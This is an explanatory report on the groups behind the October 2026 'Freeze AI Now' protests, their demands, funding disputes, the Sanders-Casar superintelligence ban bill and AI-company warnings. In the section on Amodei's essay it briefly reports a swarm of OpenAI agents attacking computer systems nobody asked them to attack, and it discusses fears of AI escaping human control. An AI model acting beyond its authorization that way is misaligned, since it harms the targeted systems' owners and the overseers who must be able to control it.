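# Who organized the October 20, 2026 "Freeze AI Now" protests

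## The October 20 protests and the AI protest groups that came before them

On October 20, 2026, students and other protesters in about 50 US cities and campuses called for a freeze on AI development under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that had launched in August, called the protests and ran the national sign-up. More than 20 national organizations backed the protests with their names and networks, and local groups and students ran the individual protests.

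News reports credit different organizers, mostly because reporters looked at the event from different places. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), from San Francisco's public broadcaster, credits Irreplaceable with organizing the rallies across the country. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide 'AI freeze' walkout* (2026) also names Irreplaceable as the national organizer, and reports that the protest drew dozens of students at SUNY Purchase, a state college north of New York City. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026), published two days before the protest, names local college students as the planners. These accounts are compatible, since an October 13 workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), invited participants to help organize the national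 walkout. A week before the protest, the national event already had a name and a demand, and people on campus were still looking for help to run it.

A walkout is a protest in which students or workers leave class or work together at a set time. Organizers used the word loosely. Irreplaceable's sign-up page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, listed "community walkouts" in places such as Leesburg, Georgia, and Portland, Maine, as well as walkouts at universities. The San Francisco walkout was a rally of about two dozen people outside an OpenAI office.

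### What a freeze is

The protesters used "freeze" to mean a halt to further AI development until the public and Congress have set rules for it. The MIT workshop described the end point as a plan for "safety, public oversight, and shared benefits". Under this wording, the halt does not depend on what rival companies or other countries do.

Earlier protesters had mostly asked for something narrower, a conditional pause, in which an AI company promises to stop developing more advanced models if every other leading company also stops. A chief executive can make this promise without falling behind, because it takes effect only when all the competitors stop too. Michael Trazzi, an organizer with the San Francisco group Stop the AI Race, told Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, what could follow once every company has agreed: "I think we can enforce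 this pausing of AI".

The weak point is the requirement that every company agree. SFist, a San Francisco news site, objected that all the Chinese companies would have to agree as well, which it thought looked impossible, and that the organizers had not made clear what they wanted a pause to accomplish. Companies would also need a way to check that their rivals had really stopped. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, quotes a statement by the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, saying it expected that Anthropic would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but only once systems existed to verify it. That comes close to the protesters' demand, but for Trazzi it would still fall short, because it states an expectation and does not commit Anthropic to pausing.

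A ban on superintelligence would forbid building AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, while leaving weaker systems alone. It has no built-in end date. In early September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that combined two of the demands, a ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on developing advanced AI. Irreplaceable linked to their announcement from its walkout page. A person can also support one of these demands and reject the rest. Sloan, a writer who marched for the conditional pause in July, said explicitly that it was not a call to outlaw language models, and would have stayed away from a march against AI in general.

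### The groups worried about losing control of AI

AI protests began very small. In May 2024, KQED found about a dozen people outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, asking for a measured pause in developing the next generation of AI. In June 2025, PauseAI, an international group whose members want anything from stricter regulation to a full stop, brought about 60 people to a London protest against Google DeepMind. The protesters complained that the company had released a model without keeping its earlier commitments on risk assessment.

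Stop AI, a Bay Area group, went further in its aims and methods. At a protest in February 2025, its members demanded that OpenAI shut down and that the government permanently ban artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do). FOX LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reported three arrests for trespassing. According to KQED, members had chained the front doors of the headquarters shut, and several were later awaiting trial over repeated protests there. The tactic drew attention, but it limits who can take part because few people will risk arrest.

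Stop the AI Race chose legal marches and a single demand. It could build on a September 2025 protest at Google DeepMind whose main request was a conditional pause. In January 2026, by the group's account, DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis said at Davos that he would be open to one. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei said there that he would "figure something out" if only he and Hassabis were in the race. The organizers also pointed to OpenAI's commitment in its charter to stop competing if another company gets closer to artificial general intelligence. They contrasted this with Anthropic's decision in February to drop its own commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous. The organizers meant the marches to turn such remarks into public promises before more of them lapsed.

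On Saturday, March 21, 2026, the group marched from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its one demand, SFist reported beforehand, was that every chief executive publicly commit to pausing frontier AI development (work on the most capable models of the day) "if every other lab does the same". Campbell saw dozens of protesters. Trazzi told her the danger was AI that can automate AI research and improve itself, which could lead to human extinction. His explanation did not mention data centers or jobs.

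The second march was larger and its makeup had changed. Stop The AI Race first announced it for June 27, with much the same route as in March, under the line "We're going bigger this time!" It took place on July 11 instead, going from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Four days earlier, Trazzi wrote that about 200 people from 13 groups would march. The demand was still the conditional pause, with China now named in it. Trazzi hoped to bring back speakers from the previous march, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, and David Krueger of the advocacy group Evitable. *Photos* (Hunter, 2026) shows protesters holding a PauseAI banner below OpenAI's offices.

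Hunter, who photographed the march for the local news site Mission Local, put the crowd at "hundreds". Sloan, who walked in it, wrote "low hundreds". Trazzi's 200 was an organizer's forecast, but it is consistent with both estimates. The crowd seems to have been a few hundred at most, which would still be several times the size of the March crowd that Campbell described.

Trazzi passed on an estimate by Scott Alexander, a blogger with many readers in the AI safety world, that about half the participants came from that world and half from "random anti-data-center-type groups". Alexander thought a march like this could only work with such a mix. His estimate is a rough impression, and nobody surveyed the crowd. Still, it suggests that by July, before the October protests, people with quite different reasons for opposing the AI companies were already marching together.

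### The protests against data centers

The other half had its own, much bigger movement. Data centers are warehouses of computers that run AI models, and people who live near them complain of higher power bills, heavy water use and pollution. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 by the end of March 2026, across 49 states. In those three months, opposition and other obstacles delayed or ended at least 75 projects worth more than $130 billion.

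One week after the San Francisco march, on July 18, these opponents held their first nationwide day of protest. It was organized by Humans First, a conservative group whose chair, Amy Kremer, had been an early leader of the Tea Party, the right-wing movement of 2009 against taxes and government overreach. When the group announced the day in June, it had 13 locations in five states, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). By the morning of the protests there were at least 125, with the most in Texas, according to Volcovici and Baertlein's *US data center protests go national as backlash grows* (2026). The final count was 142 protests in 42 states, according to Reuters' *Data center opponents stage 142 protests across 42 US states* (2026).

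The number of protest sites is a poor guide to turnout, and two local reports describe small crowds. The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But* describes dozens of protesters in heavy rain in Kenilworth, New Jersey. In the Lexington Institute's *On the Ground at the "National" Day of Protests Against Data Centers*, an observer in Charles Town, West Virginia, reports that the crowd peaked at 12 to 15 people, nearly all of them senior citizens. Two of 142 sites are too few to represent the rest, but they show that a national map of protests can include some very small ones. This could also be true of the October 20 protests.

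The same observer concluded from the crowd that there was no evidence Humans First was conservative. One person there had chanted "No GOP data centers". That conclusion confuses the organizer with the people who attended. Kremer's politics are well known and the group advertised specifically for "grassroots conservatives", but the issue also drew people on the left. The local leaders Volcovici and Baertlein interviewed included a left-leaning one in California's Imperial County and a self-described political nomad in Texas who had never organized a protest before. Unregulated AI and its rapid growth had alarmed her.

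Humans First wanted less than a freeze, since a company could meet all of its demands and keep training larger models. Kremer and some of the other organizers opposed even moratoriums on new data centers, such as the one New York had adopted. They asked for an open approval process, protection of water and health, community benefits such as well-paid union jobs, and a way to hold developers to their promises.

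Some opponents of data centers did object to AI itself. Miquel Vila of Data Center Watch, which tracks the opposition, told Fortune in June that people with no data center nearby had begun to join in because they saw stopping data centers as "the way to stop AI development". Demands on the left were moving in the same direction. The organizers of the *Unplug AI Week of Action*, announced for September 19 to 24 in New York, called for rallies at the offices of OpenAI, Amazon and Google. They objected to data centers as a source of fossil-fuel emissions and higher bills, and to AI as a threat to jobs. For the Google rally, they demanded a moratorium on data center construction and on AI in schools, and argued that "we can pause this technology" while deciding how to use it well. The announcement did not mention human extinction, but the idea of stopping first and making rules afterwards was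 already close to the October demand.

### September 17

Stop the AI Race protested again two days before that week began, with a new demand. On September 12, Amodei had called for the industry to improve its models more slowly, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also spoken in favor of government intervention. Barmann (2026), in *Tuesday Morning Topline*, noted that OpenAI had also decided around then to postpone its initial public offering. Trazzi wrote that Stop the AI Race would turn to local government because the federal government had not responded to the two executives. The group called on San Francisco's mayor and board of supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause on frontier model development in the city.

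The marchers were now asking a public authority to stop the companies whether or not anyone else stopped, instead of asking for a conditional pause. Their demand had the same basic structure as a freeze, but on the scale of one city. It is hard to see how a city could have enforced it, or what would have kept the companies from doing the work elsewhere. But the demand shows that the group had given up waiting for chief executives to make promises to each other.

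The march fell on the last day of Dreamforce, a large annual technology conference held by the software company Salesforce. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, reported only about two dozen protesters. July's march was on a Saturday and had months of notice, while this one was on a Thursday morning and was, in Trazzi's words, a "rapid-response" protest. That probably explains much of the drop in turnout.

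Both Stop the AI Race and Evitable were then on Irreplaceable's list of partners for October 20, which also included climate and labor groups but not Humans First. The speeches also combined the groups' concerns. NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Boston-Area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026) listed jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety as expected topics for speakers at the Boston protest. In San Francisco, about two dozen people again turned out, and protesters outside OpenAI's office held signs reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers". The speakers there included Max Blair, an organizer with Stop the AI Race.

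## Irreplaceable, the group that led the protests

Irreplaceable was less than three months old when it led the October 20 protests. KQED described its founders as climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and national labor unions. The group described itself a little more modestly in *Irreplaceable*, its profile on the nonprofit jobs website Idealist, writing that its team includes "veterans" of the climate movement, civil rights organizations, national unions and progressive election campaigns. A veteran of a union could be a former staff member who never led it. Both descriptions may well refer to the same few people, and neither means that a union or a civil rights organization set up the group.

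Irreplaceable names no founder, executive director, board member or major donor on its home page, in its plan or in its Idealist profile, though its website links to a "Founder's Note", in the singular. KQED named one of Irreplaceable's organizers, Jeremy Ornstein, who led the San Francisco rally. Earlier in the year, Ornstein had worked for Humans First, another new AI group.

### Staff and legal form

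The best sources on the group's structure are three job ads from before its launch. The employer left out its name and called itself a new AI advocacy organization "launching publicly in late summer 2026". It was almost certainly Irreplaceable, because Irreplaceable's profile has the same description of the team, word for word, and lists openings with the same three job titles.

According to the ads, the group has both a 501(c)(3) and a 501(c)(4), two kinds of nonprofit named after sections of the US tax code. Advocacy groups often set up both. Gifts to a 501(c)(3) charity are tax-deductible, but the charity can do only limited lobbying and cannot support candidates. A 501(c)(4) can lobby without limit and take some part in elections, but gifts to it are not deductible. Neither kind generally has to publish its donors' names. Their tax returns are public and show total income and top salaries,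 but the group launched in August 2026 and will probably not file its first return until 2027.

The group offered salaries of $150,000 to $175,000 in *Organizing Director*, $130,000 to $170,000 in *Operations Director / Manager* and $120,000 to $145,000 in *Senior Digital Manager*, all with fully paid family health insurance. Those three salaries total at least $400,000 a year. The group already had a chief of staff, a communications lead and a contractor for its digital work, and it promised applicants "real resources". It could hardly have planned to pay for all this with small donations from a public that had not yet heard of it, so somebody had probably given or promised it substantial money before August.

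The organizing director's job included "mass mobilizations" and "distributed events across the country", as well as leading volunteers from a first click to hosting a house party and then to running a local team. The digital manager was to recruit supporters through petitions, paid advertising and exchanges with partner groups, and then get them to sign up for events. So Irreplaceable was planning national days of action before it launched, although the job ads do not mention a walkout or a freeze. The October protests took much the form the ads described, with many small events run by local volunteers.

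Irreplaceable said in an undated careers form that it was not actively hiring. It may have filled the three jobs by then, but it did not name anyone who got them.

### Humans First

Humans First started the year as a nonpartisan group, but by the time it organized the July protests against data centers, it was a conservative one. The fullest account of its origins is *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, published by Transformer, which covers AI policy. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which had also given more than $10.5 million to the nonprofit that created Humans First.

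That nonprofit was the Center for AI Safety, which researches the risks of advanced AI. In 2025 two of its leaders, Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, met Joe Allen, who covered technology for *War Room*, the show hosted by Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. By Allen's account, they began talking about a new group that summer. Allen did not share their fear that AI would ruin everyone, but he thought their warnings were compelling enough to start a social movement. In January 2026, Zhang and a colleague incorporated an organization in California that became Humans First.

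The group launched publicly in March with a conservative wing led by Amy Kremer and a progressive wing led by Alexander McCoy, a former Marine and climate advocate who had helped organize events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. The group's main campaign asked politicians to refuse money from the big AI companies and their investors. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* describes a meeting that month of nearly 75 people from both political camps in a Manhattan church. Ornstein, then a "movement strategist" at Humans First, opened the meeting. From 2018 to 2022, he had been a key organizer in the Sunrise Movement, a climate group that opposed Trump.

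The two wings separated a month later, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). Humans First became an organization of "grassroots conservatives" under Kremer, who told the paper that the left and the right use different language and work in different ways. She had also helped organize the rally that preceded the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol, though she took no part in the attack. Progressives might understandably not want to join her group.

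Transformer gives another reason for the split. Critics with access to Trump had portrayed Humans First as a front for liberal donors, and Trump often distrusts groups friendly with Democrats. This seems compatible with Kremer's explanation, since she needed conservatives' trust to have any influence on the president. Allen, who had wanted a movement outside the parties, left the group over the split.

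The progressive wing was supposed to become a separate organization. When Transformer published its account, around August, the separation was still under way and nobody had announced a director. McCoy had helped with it and then left. The article does not name the new organization.

### The job ad from May

In May, a "New Grassroots AI Org" advertised on Idealist for someone to lead it. The job ad, *Executive Director*, said the organization had come out of Humans First, which was "now the conservative arm", and was building a left-of-center movement. The director would earn $250,000 to $300,000 and report to a board. The ad said "We are funded, moving fast" and mentioned "serious backers" without naming any. The director was to build an organization that could win federal AI legislation between 2027 and 2030, and to build it quickly enough to influence the 2028 elections.

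The employer did not call itself Irreplaceable, and Irreplaceable does not mention Humans First on its home page, in its plan or in its Idealist profile. Any link between them is therefore an inference. The main evidence is how closely their demands match:

| Subject | Idealist job ad, May 2026 | Idealist profile of Irreplaceable | Irreplaceable home page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom and control | "Protect Americans' fundamental freedoms from harmful AI impacts" | Federal policy that "protects everyone's freedoms" | "A say": the public decides how and where to use AI |
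| The economy | "Ensure AI benefits all Americans, not just a few companies" | Policy that "ensures everyone benefits economically from AI" | "A stake": an economy "that works for all of us" |
| The most dangerous AI | "Prevent the development of superintelligent AI that could cause catastrophic harm" | Policy that "prevents the development of superintelligence that poses existential risks" | "A slowdown": no AI systems "that pose existential risks" |

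The ad and the profile list the same three demands in the same order, with much of the same wording. The home page matches the ad less closely, because "a say" is about who makes the decisions, while the ad's first demand is about freedoms.

Similar demands alone would not be enough to identify the employer in the ad. Humans in Control, a separate group despite its name, also wants AI to help people instead of replacing them, opposes building AI that people cannot control, and hopes to influence the 2028 election. But it cannot be the employer, because Vael Gates founded it in January 2026, so it did not need a founding director in May, and it describes itself as cross-partisan. It later became one of Irreplaceable's partners for October 20.

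Irreplaceable and the unnamed employer also both have a 501(c)(3) and a 501(c)(4), and both aim for federal law by about 2030. The ad's deadline was June 3, which would fit a launch in August. Ornstein worked for Humans First in March and for Irreplaceable in October. Each of these facts is weak evidence, since many advocacy groups have both kinds of entity and organizers often change employers. Still, it would be quite a coincidence if two left-of-center groups with the same demands, structure and timetable had started in the same few months, so Irreplaceable is probably the progressive offshoot of Humans First.

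If so, KQED's description of the founders omits an important fact, that Center for AI Safety staff incorporated the organization Irreplaceable came from. The word "founder" would also be ambiguous, because in May the employer wanted a "founding leader" for an organization that already had money. Whoever wrote the Founder's Note could have been hired after others started the group.

### A say, a stake, a slowdown

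Irreplaceable sums up its program as "a say, a stake, a slowdown". The first two are broad aims, and the group's home page does not propose a particular tax, labor law or licensing system to achieve them. This probably helps the group recruit people with different complaints. The home page mentions lost jobs, children's safety, electricity bills and a "doomsday machine" that it says the companies admit to building.

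The third demand is stronger than the term "a slowdown" suggests. Irreplaceable wants to prevent the development of any AI that poses an existential risk (a risk to humanity's survival), while a company that slows down can still build a dangerous system later. The demand is closer to a ban on superintelligence than to a pause. It also differs from the October freeze, which would be broader but temporary.

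Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* gives each year a task:

- In 2026, build a base of supporters among people who are already angry about data centers, power bills, layoffs and the effects of AI on children. The group hopes to bring in millions.
- In 2027, convene a coalition. Workers, parents, teachers, nurses and faith leaders would join labor, consumer, child safety and climate organizations to agree on a federal agenda.
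- In 2028, press every candidate to endorse a say, a stake and a slowdown in return for the movement's support.
- In 2029, get a new president and Congress to act within their first hundred days. Members of Congress who side with the AI companies would face "hundreds of angry people at every town hall".
- By January 1, 2030, have binding rules in place.

The last two steps leave little time. A new president's first hundred days would finish around the end of April 2029, eight months before the deadline. Federal agencies often need more than eight months to write rules under a new law, so Congress would probably have to write most of the binding rules into the law itself. The plan also depends heavily on the 2028 election, and Irreplaceable does not explain what it would do if the winners opposed the plan.

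The coalition came together earlier than planned. By October 14, 2026, Irreplaceable's walkout page listed 18 partner organizations, including a nurses' union, a consumer group and several climate groups, which are among the kinds of members the plan called for in 2027. But these organizations had joined for one day of protest. The planned coalition would have to agree on what federal law should contain, which is harder, and a nurses' union and a group worried about human extinction could easily want different provisions.

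The demand for an immediate freeze was also ahead of the plan, in which Congress is not expected to act until 2029. Irreplaceable kept a link to the plan on its walkout page, so it apparently saw no conflict. It could be using the demand to build its base in 2026 while expecting to win a law only later. But someone who shares the fears of the AI researchers quoted on that page might think 2029 is too late.

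### The charge that donors manufacture opposition to AI

In November 2025, nine months before Irreplaceable launched, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, claimed that Americans' distrust of AI was not organic. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and said billionaires from the effective altruism movement were behind it. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and many of them worry that AI could cause a catastrophe.

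Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who had documented hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or even a moratorium. She estimated that a few donors had put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI. She named Open Philanthropy, backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, as by far the largest. She concluded that the movement was top-down, not grassroots. A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on risks that leaders of both parties recognize.

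Weiss-Blatt's figures show that donors paid for a lot of research and advocacy, but not that the money made the public distrust AI. As evidence of that, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. But the two countries differ in many other ways that could affect the answers, including their economies and press.

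Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, while the billionaires talk about other things. This is a good reply to Sacks, since a successful propaganda campaign would presumably have spread the donors' own fears. It is a weaker defense of a group like Irreplaceable, which plans to recruit people through their anger about bills and layoffs but also wants to stop AI that could threaten human survival. A critic could accept that the anger is real but object that donors are using it for a different cause.

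In March 2026, the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel made the charge against Humans First, arguing that the group was astroturf, a campaign by wealthy backers that poses as a grassroots movement. In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, he complained that effective altruists had founded the group but did not appear on its website. Sacks shared Schachtel's criticism online during the Manhattan church meeting, and Elon Musk called it "troubling".

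In reply, Ornstein told NBC News that the Center for AI Safety had incubated Humans First and given it an initial loan, which the group would repay from donations. Allen denied that anyone had recruited him as a stooge. The Center for AI Safety wrote that the less influence effective altruism has on AI safety, the better. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that she had taken no money from Moskovitz, and that he had not given to the Center for AI Safety for several years.

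Transformer later confirmed Schachtel's claim that people from the Center for AI Safety had set up the group. Kremer also told Transformer that Humans First had not yet repaid the loan, but she declined to give the amount. Her denial may be accurate, but some of the loan could still have come from Moskovitz's earlier gifts to the center.

Much less is public about Irreplaceable's money. It calls itself "people-powered" and takes donations through ActBlue, a fundraising platform for Democrats and progressive groups. Its home page and plan don't include a budget, the share of its money that comes from small donors, or a response to the astroturf charge. The salaries it offered before the launch suggest larger backers. If it placed the May ad, it had larger backers by then. But nothing in its pages or in the reporting on Humans First shows that Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving or the Center for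 AI Safety gave it money.

Protesters can have real concerns even if they have wealthy backers. In a 2025 Pew poll that Transformer cites, about half of both Democrats and Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. At the July protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, Transformer's reporter met people who had come because of the data center and knew little about Humans First beyond its name.

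The AI industry also pays to recruit supporters. According to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*, the industry-backed group Build American AI spent $500,000 to $600,000 on ads to build a list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" advocates, or about a dollar per name. Irreplaceable also wanted its digital manager to use paid recruitment, so the length of its list would be weak evidence of support. Leaving class or work on a Tuesday to protest shows more commitment than filling in a form after seeing an ad. But donors could still have influenced what the protesters were asked to demand, and this is hard to judge while Irreplaceable's main backers are unknown.

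## The call for a freeze and the organizations that joined

In August, Irreplaceable was asking for a slowdown. Its petition for a freeze appears to date from September, based on the label in the petition's web address. Irreplaceable published seven quotations in support of it, all from September 3 to 14. Most are warnings from people who build AI.

Alarm inside the AI companies had been growing since the summer. On July 28, more than 1,200 employees, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if this ever became necessary, Fortune (2026) reported, but they did not yet call for a slowdown. By early September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), executives and researchers increasingly thought they could not safely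 slow the race on their own. They wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole industry.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sanders' Senate office, calls the bill "forthcoming legislation", so supporters had an outline but perhaps no final text.

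The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal regulator was operating and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The pause has no end date, and creating the cabinet-level agency, staffing it and writing its rules could easily take years. Anyone who wanted AI development to stay paused would have a reason to delay that work.

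The ban's scope depends on how superintelligence is defined. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's short summary of the bill, defines it as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is a much lower bar than requiring AI to far exceed the best humans. The summary doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average person or a leading expert. If it means an average person, the ban might cover models that companies were already selling. The announcement sets a higher bar, describing systems that "surpass human intelligence". A second part of the definition covers any AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

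The wording matters because the penalties are severe. The new agency would supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems, and people who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves them.

Sanders and Casar presented their bill as a way to make AI companies keep their promises. Meta and OpenAI had said in 2025 that they would stop development if their technology became too dangerous to operate safely, and Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023. Sanders's office complained that none of them had taken meaningful steps to honor these commitments. Stop the AI Race had made a similar complaint about Anthropic in the spring, but had asked for a new promise rather than a law.

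On the same day, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced a far milder measure in the House, the Stop Rogue AI Act. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that the act would direct a federal standards institute to publish voluntary guidelines for safely using AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

### The people Irreplaceable quoted

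Irreplaceable published the quotations under the heading "In their own words". Five are from current or former staff and executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, and two are from senators. None mentions the walkout, and the people quoted wanted quite different things.

Of the people from the AI companies, Jacob Coxon came closest to the protesters' position. He worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and resigned from Anthropic on September 8. His post about it had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026). Irreplaceable accurately quotes his charge that neither company is acting responsibly and that both are "gambling with our lives". CTech, an Israeli technology news site, reported that he thought preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.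 This is close to a freeze, but much more tentative than the protesters' call for one now.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research (making AI do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Irreplaceable quotes him as saying that people there "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he puts the chance above 10% within the next decade. It leaves out his next sentence, which appears in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger wrote that he believed Anthropic "is trying its best", but that it did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. That sentence defends the company but would also have helped the protesters, so the cut doesn't look like an attempt to mislead. Hubinger did not ask for a halt in his reply.

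Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, wrote on September 10 that AI might kill everyone and that "we need to slow down". His position is closer to Irreplaceable's August program than to its October slogan.

Amodei's quotation is the most likely to mislead readers. Irreplaceable quotes one sentence from his September 12 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Amodei immediately adds that progress "will still seem fast", then explains that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had.

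His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. Anthropic would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, so they could check whether the company kept its commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which would not by itself slow AI development.

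Amodei also explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk. He was also newly worried because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. A protester could accept all of this and conclude that development should stop. Amodei would presumably reply, as he argues early in the essay, that refusing to build AI means either losing its benefits or leaving it to authoritarian powers.

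Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on September 14 that AI progress could go very badly in two ways, the first being that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Irreplaceable's quotation omits the second. On September 3, Altman had told Axios he suspected that OpenAI would from then on "be paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety", according to The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI*. That prediction leaves OpenAI to judge when it has made enough progress.

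Neither chief executive supported a freeze by the end of November. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Altman wanted limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people, but still called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Amodei wanted a "speed limit" and had postponed pretraining of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks.

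Sanders clearly asked for a halt, and his quotation matches the announcement of his bill. The other senator, Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy, was recommending something he had just read, probably Coxon's post from the day before. Murphy wrote that the problem of companies racing to build a "death machine" could "easily be solved", but he offers no solution in the quoted lines.

Irreplaceable mainly used the quotations to show that people who build AI think it could kill everyone. They are good evidence of that, but a visitor who saw Amodei's sentence under the words "Freeze AI Now" could easily conclude that these people support a freeze, for which the quotations are poor evidence.

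Axios noted that outsiders cannot check such vague warnings, and that critics accuse the companies of exaggerating to raise their valuations and attract favorable regulation. This accusation is awkward for a protest against "big tech CEOs" that quotes two of them as evidence of the danger. It does not fit Coxon well, because he had quit and was accusing his former employers of irresponsibility.

### What the freeze would stop

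Irreplaceable's public demand was "Freeze AI Now", and it said the people should determine the future of AI, "not big tech CEOs". Boston 25 News reported that organizers in Boston called for a national freeze on AI development and more public participation in decisions about the technology. KQED reported that the protesters wanted the rules made during the freeze to cover the use of AI as well as its development.

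These descriptions give the same purpose for the freeze but leave out most of the details of how it would work. "AI development" could mean training models more powerful than today's, or it could include improving existing models, or all AI research. A narrow freeze would not affect most of the industry's products, while a broad one might even stop the safety research for which Amodei wanted more time. The descriptions also give no end date, no test for whether the new rules are good enough to end the freeze, and no indication of who would impose it. Congress would presumably have to, since the protesters did not want to leave the decision to the companies, but Congress was unlikely to act within weeks.

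The Sanders-Casar bill fills several of these gaps with a regulator, penalties and a condition for ending the pause, although "advanced AI" is still vague in the summary. The protesters' demand is easiest to understand as support for something like the bill's pause. But a person could sign a petition to freeze AI without wanting a permanent ban on superintelligence or 20-year prison terms.

The freeze also differs from the demand in Irreplaceable's August program for a "slowdown" that ends in a "legal wall" against dangerous AI. The freeze is perhaps closer to the first of the group's three demands, "a say", because it is meant to give the public time to decide.

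Irreplaceable has not explained the change. The warnings of early September are the obvious reason, but the change may also have been tactical. After September 12, the chief executive of Anthropic was calling for slower progress. A group that wanted to rally people against the AI companies would have seemed to agree with him if it had kept asking for a slowdown.

### The nuclear freeze of 1982

Irreplaceable also linked its call for a freeze to the nuclear freeze movement, telling supporters, "They walked out in 1982. Now it's our turn". It said that experts had called a nuclear freeze naive, that a million people filled New York's Central Park on June 12, 1982, and that "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink".

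*Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026), an article in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, recommends the same model for AI. It too gives an estimate of 1 million for the crowd on June 12, 1982, and it calls the protest the largest in American history up to then. The protest was not a walkout, though, because it took place on a Saturday. Irreplaceable illustrated the story with a photograph of marchers from 2022, which it labeled as such.

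The claim about Washington and Moscow is much weaker. Neither government adopted the freeze. In May 1982, a month before the rally, President Reagan had already proposed talks on reducing long-range missiles. The House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected one that October. In November 1983 the United States began deploying new medium-range missiles in Western Europe, and Soviet negotiators left the talks in Geneva in protest. So relations got worse for well over a year after the rally.

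In December 1987, five years after the rally, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to destroy all their ground-launched missiles of short and medium range, which went further than a freeze. The large movement behind the rally may have contributed by making arms control popular and giving Reagan a reason to negotiate. But the treaty also had other causes. Mikhail Gorbachev had by then come to power in Moscow with very different ideas from his predecessors', and it is hard to separate the effect of one protest from that change.

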